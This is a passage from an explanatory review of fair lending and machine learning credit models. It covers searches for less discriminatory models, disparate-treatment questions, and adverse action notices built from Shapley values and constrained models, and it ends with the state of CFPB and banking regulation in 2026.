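Laufer and colleagues tested the simplest kind of search, which retrains the same type of model with different random numbers or a different random sample of the data. They trained 10,000 models for each method. They then repeatedly drew 100 of those models, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured its disparity again on fresh data.

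On a well-known data set about incomes, the search cut the gap between groups by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, compared with the average of the models drawn. The cut was 1.7 points for logistic regression and between 0.6 and 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests became slightly better at prediction, while the logistic regression became worse. On a small German credit data set, which had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no statistically significant reduction.

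The model that looked least discriminatory on the first set of data often did not on the second. With random forests, the search picked the right model only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later look better than the one it chose, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, ask when a lender may stop. Their rule compares the cost of training one more model with its likely benefit:

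stop when value of a unit of improvement × expected improvement from one more model ≤ cost of training it

The lender doesn't know how much improvement to expect from training more models, but an algorithm can calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

In tests that included mortgage data, the most and least discriminatory models often differed by about 20% in disparity and usually by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense did not justify failing to search for a less discriminatory model.

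However, the samples had only 3,000 records, and a real credit model may learn from millions. Hays and colleagues expect that with more data, each model would be more expensive to train and retrained models would be more alike, leaving less to gain from retraining. Their results also suggest that a lender who trains thousands of models needs to vary other things besides the random numbers.

Upstart, the lender that used education and employment data, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, according to Black, Koepke and colleagues. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. To look for alternatives, it then tried every subset of the model's inputs and various hyperparameters. Upstart's performance measure had a margin of uncertainty, and the monitor reasoned that any alternative within that margin served the company's purpose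 about as well.

The search took almost two years and found several less discriminatory models that qualified, but it changed nothing for borrowers. Upstart declined to adopt the approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether one model performs as well as another, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

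Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model, because plaintiffs lack the data and expertise to do so. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) would leave the search to plaintiffs, arguing that they are best placed to keep defendants honest if they get access to testing data.

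*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. A plaintiff can fit it by training as few as seven small models and then extend it to the large model in dispute. The paper tests the formula only on synthetic data, and a plaintiff would still need a sample of the company's data, so for now the lender is much better placed to search for a fairer model.

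### Does choosing by disparity count as disparate treatment?

A lender that picks a model for its higher adverse impact ratio (AIR) uses data on race after training instead of during it. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that this is lawful. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, but that case was about the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which does not bind private companies directly. It was also about using race to decide on individual applicants. A developer who compares two models is not deciding on any individual applicant, and the chosen model applies the same neutral rules to everyone.

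This is a good argument for choosing among a handful of finished models, but an evolutionary search is harder to classify. It uses the disparity of each batch of models to design the next, so the search learns from race even though no single model has race as an input. Adversarial debiasing also learns from race and produces a model that doesn't use it. Yet Hall and colleagues favour evolutionary search and distrust adversarial debiasing, while Black, Koepke and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns. Neither group offers a clear principle for distinguishing the two methods.

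A lawyer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that modellers at one institution could check a model's disparity with an automatic tool, but only a limited number of times. The lawyer feared that with 150 attempts they could infer the demographic data. At another firm, the legal department approved a search that used disparity as a reward for each round of changes, because it used race only indirectly. Black, Bogen and colleagues think the industry's view of disparate treatment is too strict.

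The CFPB's 2026 commentary on proxies adds some risk because it covers neutral criteria designed to help people of a particular race. An opponent could argue that this includes choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants. The lender could answer that the model serves its business just as well as the one it rejected.

Keeping race out of training can also make a model less accurate for some groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that the model's risk estimates did not match actual default rates in every group. Adding race and gender corrected the mismatch and, in the researchers' analysis, would have eliminated the price differences between equally creditworthy borrowers. They note that using such a model would be illegal. A search that aims only to raise AIR would not necessarily correct the mismatch, because AIR doesn't measure accuracy.

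### What lenders do

Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. Most said they reduced disparities mainly through "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender retrains the model once for each input, leaving that input out.

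The drop-one method, which removes one input at a time, tests very few alternatives. With ten inputs it produces ten alternatives, although there are 1,023 ways to choose at least one of the ten. It can also miss a disparity that two correlated inputs both carry, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. Several interviewees said that the method no longer works for complex models. A few firms train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% to 2% of the best. One engineer's firm used adversarial networks and found them far more effective than drop-one.

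Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build models, to avoid any suspicion of disparate treatment. At some firms the builders can't see the results of the disparity tests either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. This makes the third and fourth steps of the recommended search difficult, since the person who knows which inputs cause the disparity can't change them. Some firms now let the builders finish their best model first and then test it for disparities themselves.

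When a search finds an alternative, business executives usually decide whether to use it. Some modellers reject any loss of performance. Yet one interviewee pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. Lenders that tolerate this for convenience seem to have little reason to reject a smaller loss for a fairer model. The two-point loss in Schmidt and Stephens's example would be the most that even the more ambitious firms would accept.

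Interviewees said that government examinations drove this work far more than the threat of lawsuits. Examiners visit lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, and expect to see a documented search. This pressure gets lenders to do the search but can also reduce it to paperwork. One former regulator who is now an engineer saw a large difference between firms that want to show they tried and firms that want to find a better model. A lawyer at another institution said that the institution often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data.

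The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favorably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The bureau had already said in a 2025 memo that it would no longer base bias examinations or enforcement on statistical evidence alone.

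## How can a machine learning model give the reasons for a refusal?

A lender must tell the applicants it refuses why it refused them. This adverse action notice gives them a chance to spot a mistake. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (Chen, 2018), a position paper by an employee of the bank Capital One, cites a federal study in which 5% of Americans had credit report errors that hurt their creditworthiness. A traditional scorecard gives points for each feature, so a lender can easily see where an applicant lost them. A machine learning model may combine features in ways that leave no such list of points. Hall advises restricting the model so that people can follow it, and then calculating each feature's contribution to the individual decision.

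### What the notice must contain

Once an application is complete, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It must give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

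The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but that list doesn't satisfy ECOA's requirement to give the reasons for a refusal. A lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts has to name the debts, not just say that it consulted a credit report. If an applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

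### Two ways to rank the reasons

The commentary gives two example methods for choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it become the reasons. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

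The two can disagree. Suppose an invented scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 210, and an applicant scores 160:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 40 | 60 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Length of history | 70 | 95 | 25 | 85 | 15 |
| Recent enquiries | 50 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 160 | 215 | 55 | 250 | 90 |

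People who just pass this scorecard tend to use a lot of their available credit and make up for it with long credit histories. The applicant's biggest problem is a short history when compared with them, but heavy credit use when compared with everybody, in which case history ranks last. If the lender gives only two reasons, they are history and credit use under the first comparison, and credit use and enquiries under the second.

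Both answers comply with Regulation B. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either one. Lenders therefore have considerable freedom, but their choice of method matters to applicants, who can pay down a card in a few months but have to wait for their credit history to lengthen.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the players are the features. The calculation starts from a baseline prediction, such as the average for a group of applicants. It then replaces the baseline's features with the applicant's own, one at a time, and records how much the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came before it, so the calculation averages over every possible order:

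Shapley value of a feature = average over all orders of (prediction after adding the feature − prediction before adding it)

Three features can be ordered in six ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million, so practical methods avoid going through every order. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values efficiently, and Deep SHAP approximates them for neural networks.

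On the invented scorecard, the order makes no difference. With all applicants as the baseline, adding the applicant's credit use always replaces 90 points with 40, so its Shapley value is −50. The same reasoning applies to any additive model, meaning one whose score is a sum of separate points for each feature:

Shapley value of a feature = applicant's points − baseline group's average points

The values for all three features are −50, −15 and −25, which are the shortfalls under the second method. If the baseline is the group that just passes, the values are −20, −25 and −10, which are the shortfalls under the first method. For an additive model, a lender therefore chooses between the commentary's two methods when it picks a baseline.

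*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes both official methods as generally aligned with high-quality Shapley values. This is true only if the lender chooses the baseline carefully. The 2020 white paper, *Machine Learning*, notes that a lender can change the baseline to suit its reading of Regulation B, and suggests comparing a rejected customer with the average for customers who were not rejected. But that group includes people far above the pass mark, so it matches neither method. A baseline drawn from the training data may also match neither, because a lender knows repayment only for loans it made. A lender using one of these baselines would need to check that its reasons are substantially similar to those from an official method.

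Shapley values also depend on the scale on which they are calculated. Many models add up contributions on one scale and then convert the total into a probability, and the simple formula holds only before the conversion. In the 2020 mortgage experiment, Gill and colleagues calculated Shapley values before the conversion for boosted trees and after it for the neural network, so the sizes of the two sets of values cannot be compared.

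### Reasons from a question the model never asked

When features interact, Shapley values can attribute part of an applicant's predicted risk to a feature that played no part in that applicant's path through the model. For example, a small decision tree might first check whether the applicant recently paid late. If so, it predicts a 40% risk of default without checking credit use. If not, it predicts 20% for heavy credit users and 10% for others.

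An applicant has paid late and uses credit heavily. The baseline is a person who has done neither and has a risk of 10%. If the calculation adds the late payment first, the risk rises by 30 points and credit use adds nothing. If it adds credit use first, the risk rises by 10 points and the late payment adds 20. The averages are 25 points for the late payment and 5 for credit use, even though the tree did not check this applicant's credit use.

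Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, found the same effect in a decision tree that they trained on credit card data. They consider it probably helpful, since a slightly different tree might have tested the features in another order, and Shapley values would make the notices more consistent. Their reasoning makes sense statistically but fits awkwardly with a rule about factors "actually considered or scored", because credit use is part of the scoring system but the tree reached this decision without it. A lender with a single tree would probably be safer checking each reason against the applicant's path. The problem should be smaller in a model with hundreds of trees, because most important features will appear on at least one of the applicant's paths.

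### Why Hall wants a constrained model as well

An explanation of a model's decision can be accurate even when the decision is a bad one. Hall, Gill and Schmidt show this with an unconstrained boosted-tree model that predicts credit card default. Shapley values showed that the model relied heavily on whether the customer's most recent payment was on time, and an analysis of its errors showed that it relied on this too much. It often missed defaults by customers who had just paid on time, and often predicted default for late payers who went on to pay. A refusal notice citing "recent repayment status" would have been accurate, but some of the customers who received it would have been good risks. They conclude that explanations help people understand a model, but that it must be tested for errors and discrimination before people can trust it.

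The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Hall, Gill and Schmidt agree that lenders should use interpretable models, but they still use explanation methods alongside them. An interpretable model shows how the whole system works, and Shapley values rank the factors in one customer's decision. Hall had already combined explanations with a constrained boosted-tree model in *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018).

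Monotonic constraints also make notices less likely to mislead, because they prevent the predicted risk from falling as a factor such as debt-to-income ratio rises. Under the CFPB's rule, a lender need not say how a factor counted, so an applicant who reads "debt-to-income ratio" will assume that the ratio was too high. That guess could be wrong in an unconstrained model, where a higher ratio may lower the predicted risk over part of the range.

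Such constraints may cover only some of a model's features. In the 2020 experiment, Gill and colleagues constrained the effects of debt, income, the size of the loan relative to the property, and one indicator of the loan's term, but not property value, which was among the model's three most important features. For some borrowers with low predicted risk, a higher property value lowered the prediction further, while for others the prediction rose and fell as the value increased. A borrower told only "property value" could not have known whether a higher value would have helped or hurt.

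### What the constraints cost in accuracy

Gill and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained versions of both model types. One of their eight performance measures was the area under the curve (AUC). On the mortgage data, this is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen high-priced loan a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen ordinary loan. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

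| Data | Model type | AUC without constraints | AUC with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Boosted trees | 0.828 | 0.814 |
| Mortgages | Neural network | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| Simulated | Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.842 |
| Simulated | Neural network | 0.850 | 0.851 |

On the mortgage data, the constrained trees did about 3.5% worse on average across all eight measures, and the constrained network did about 1% worse. The choice between trees and networks mattered more than the constraints did.

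These results support the 2021 review's claim that lenders no longer face a strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But constraints lowered the performance of boosted trees from 0.828 to 0.814. This 1.7% fall is about as much as the more ambitious lenders will give up for a fairer model, so a lender that accepts it may have less room to give up performance to reduce a disparity. The mortgage models also had only ten inputs, and the effect of constraints could be larger or smaller in a model with hundreds.

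Interpretable models also differ in who can understand them. According to the review, only advanced technical staff can understand monotonic boosted trees and explainable neural networks, whereas a lawyer or business manager could probably read a short decision tree or list of rules. The 2020 comparison tested only the first two kinds. It therefore gives good reason to think that a lender would lose little accuracy by using a model that specialists can inspect, but it does not show how much the lender would lose by using one that a compliance lawyer could read.

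### Correlated features and unstable reasons

Hall and his co-authors also warn that explanations can be unreliable. Many explanation techniques become less accurate when features are correlated, and two similar models can produce different reasons for the same applicant. Retraining a model on newer data can also change the reasons.

An example shows how the two problems are connected. Credit use and total card balance usually rise together, so a model can predict about equally well from either. Suppose model A takes 40 points off an applicant's score for credit use and 30 for a short history, while model B takes off 20 for credit use, 20 for card balance and 30 for a short history. Both models take off 70 points, but the main reason is credit use in A and short history in B.

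The remedy in the review is to treat strongly correlated features as one group when explaining a decision. In the example, a group for card debt would account for 40 points and rank first in both models. The notice still has to name something specific that the lender scored, so a lender could use the group for ranking and then name the features in it. According to the white paper, grouping probably works only with constrained models, because an unconstrained one may depend on local relationships that an overall correlation doesn't capture.

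The white paper said lenders should also pair explanations with constrained, stable models, test whether explanations are stable, and use techniques with consistency guarantees. It named Tree SHAP as the technique with the strongest guarantees. A year later, the review said only that lenders "may consider" such steps, and it did not single out Tree SHAP.

The softer wording seems right because "consistency" has a narrow technical meaning here. It guarantees that a feature's Shapley value won't shrink if the model changes to rely on that feature more. Two equally good models, such as A and B, can still rely on different features and both have correct Shapley values.

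The 2020 experiment suggests that constraints don't solve this either. On the same mortgages, the constrained trees relied mostly on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, while the explainable network put more weight on property value, loan amount and income. Gill and colleagues also found the network highly sensitive to its random starting values, so a lender could get different reasons by training it again. This makes stability testing the most important remedy. A lender could retrain its model several times on fresh samples and count how often the top four reasons change for the same refused applicants.

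Giving reasons for a refusal is in some tension with the search for less discriminatory models. That search depends on having many models that predict about equally well, and the reasons for a refusal can change from one of these models to the next.

### Explanations that people can use

A stable and accurate reason may still mean little to the applicant. The review acknowledges that most applicants can't easily follow machine learning explanations and advises lenders to design for less technical readers, but gives little detail. In 2018, Chen had proposed several hypotheses to test on people. One was that different explanations would satisfy experts and the public. Another was that people would prefer directly measurable features, such as salary, to a composite built from many data points.

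Chen also expected people to prefer explanations from a simple approximation of a complex model. Hall, Gill and Schmidt are wary of relying on such approximations alone. When they fitted one to a decision tree's predictions for higher-risk credit card customers, it captured 73% of the variation. That may be enough to help a modeller see a pattern, but a notice has to describe the factors actually scored. Methods that work on the model itself fit this legal requirement better, even if readers would find the approximation clearer.

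A lender could also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. The scorecard applicant is 50 points short. If paying down cards would raise the credit use score from 40 to 90, the counterfactual is to use less credit. This is more practical than "length of history", the top reason under the first official method. But a notice that gave only the counterfactual could leave out a principal reason, which the CFPB forbids. The review describes counterfactuals as generally aligned with the official methods, but in this example the alignment depends on which method the lender picks. A lender could avoid the problem by giving the required reasons first and adding the counterfactual as advice.

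None of these explanations can replace a test for discrimination. A model that doesn't use race has no Shapley value for race, even if its approval rates differ widely by race. Hall, Gill and Schmidt also warn that a company can use explanations to make a harmful model look acceptable.

### The rules in late 2026

The commentary still requires lenders to give accurate and specific reasons for a refusal, and it makes no exception for complex models. However, the CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on the subject, so lenders can no longer cite them as the bureau's current position. Circular 2022-03 dealt with notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 with the proper use of the regulation's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

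The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not change this duty. The summary of the rule in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's online edition of the regulation, mentions no change to notices.

Banks have lost a second reason to document how their models work. According to the 2021 review, banks often met SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, partly by recording which features drive a model overall. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers machine learning models of the kind Hall discusses but excludes generative AI. It mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to check a model whose theory is hard to evaluate.

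The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information about how banks use AI.
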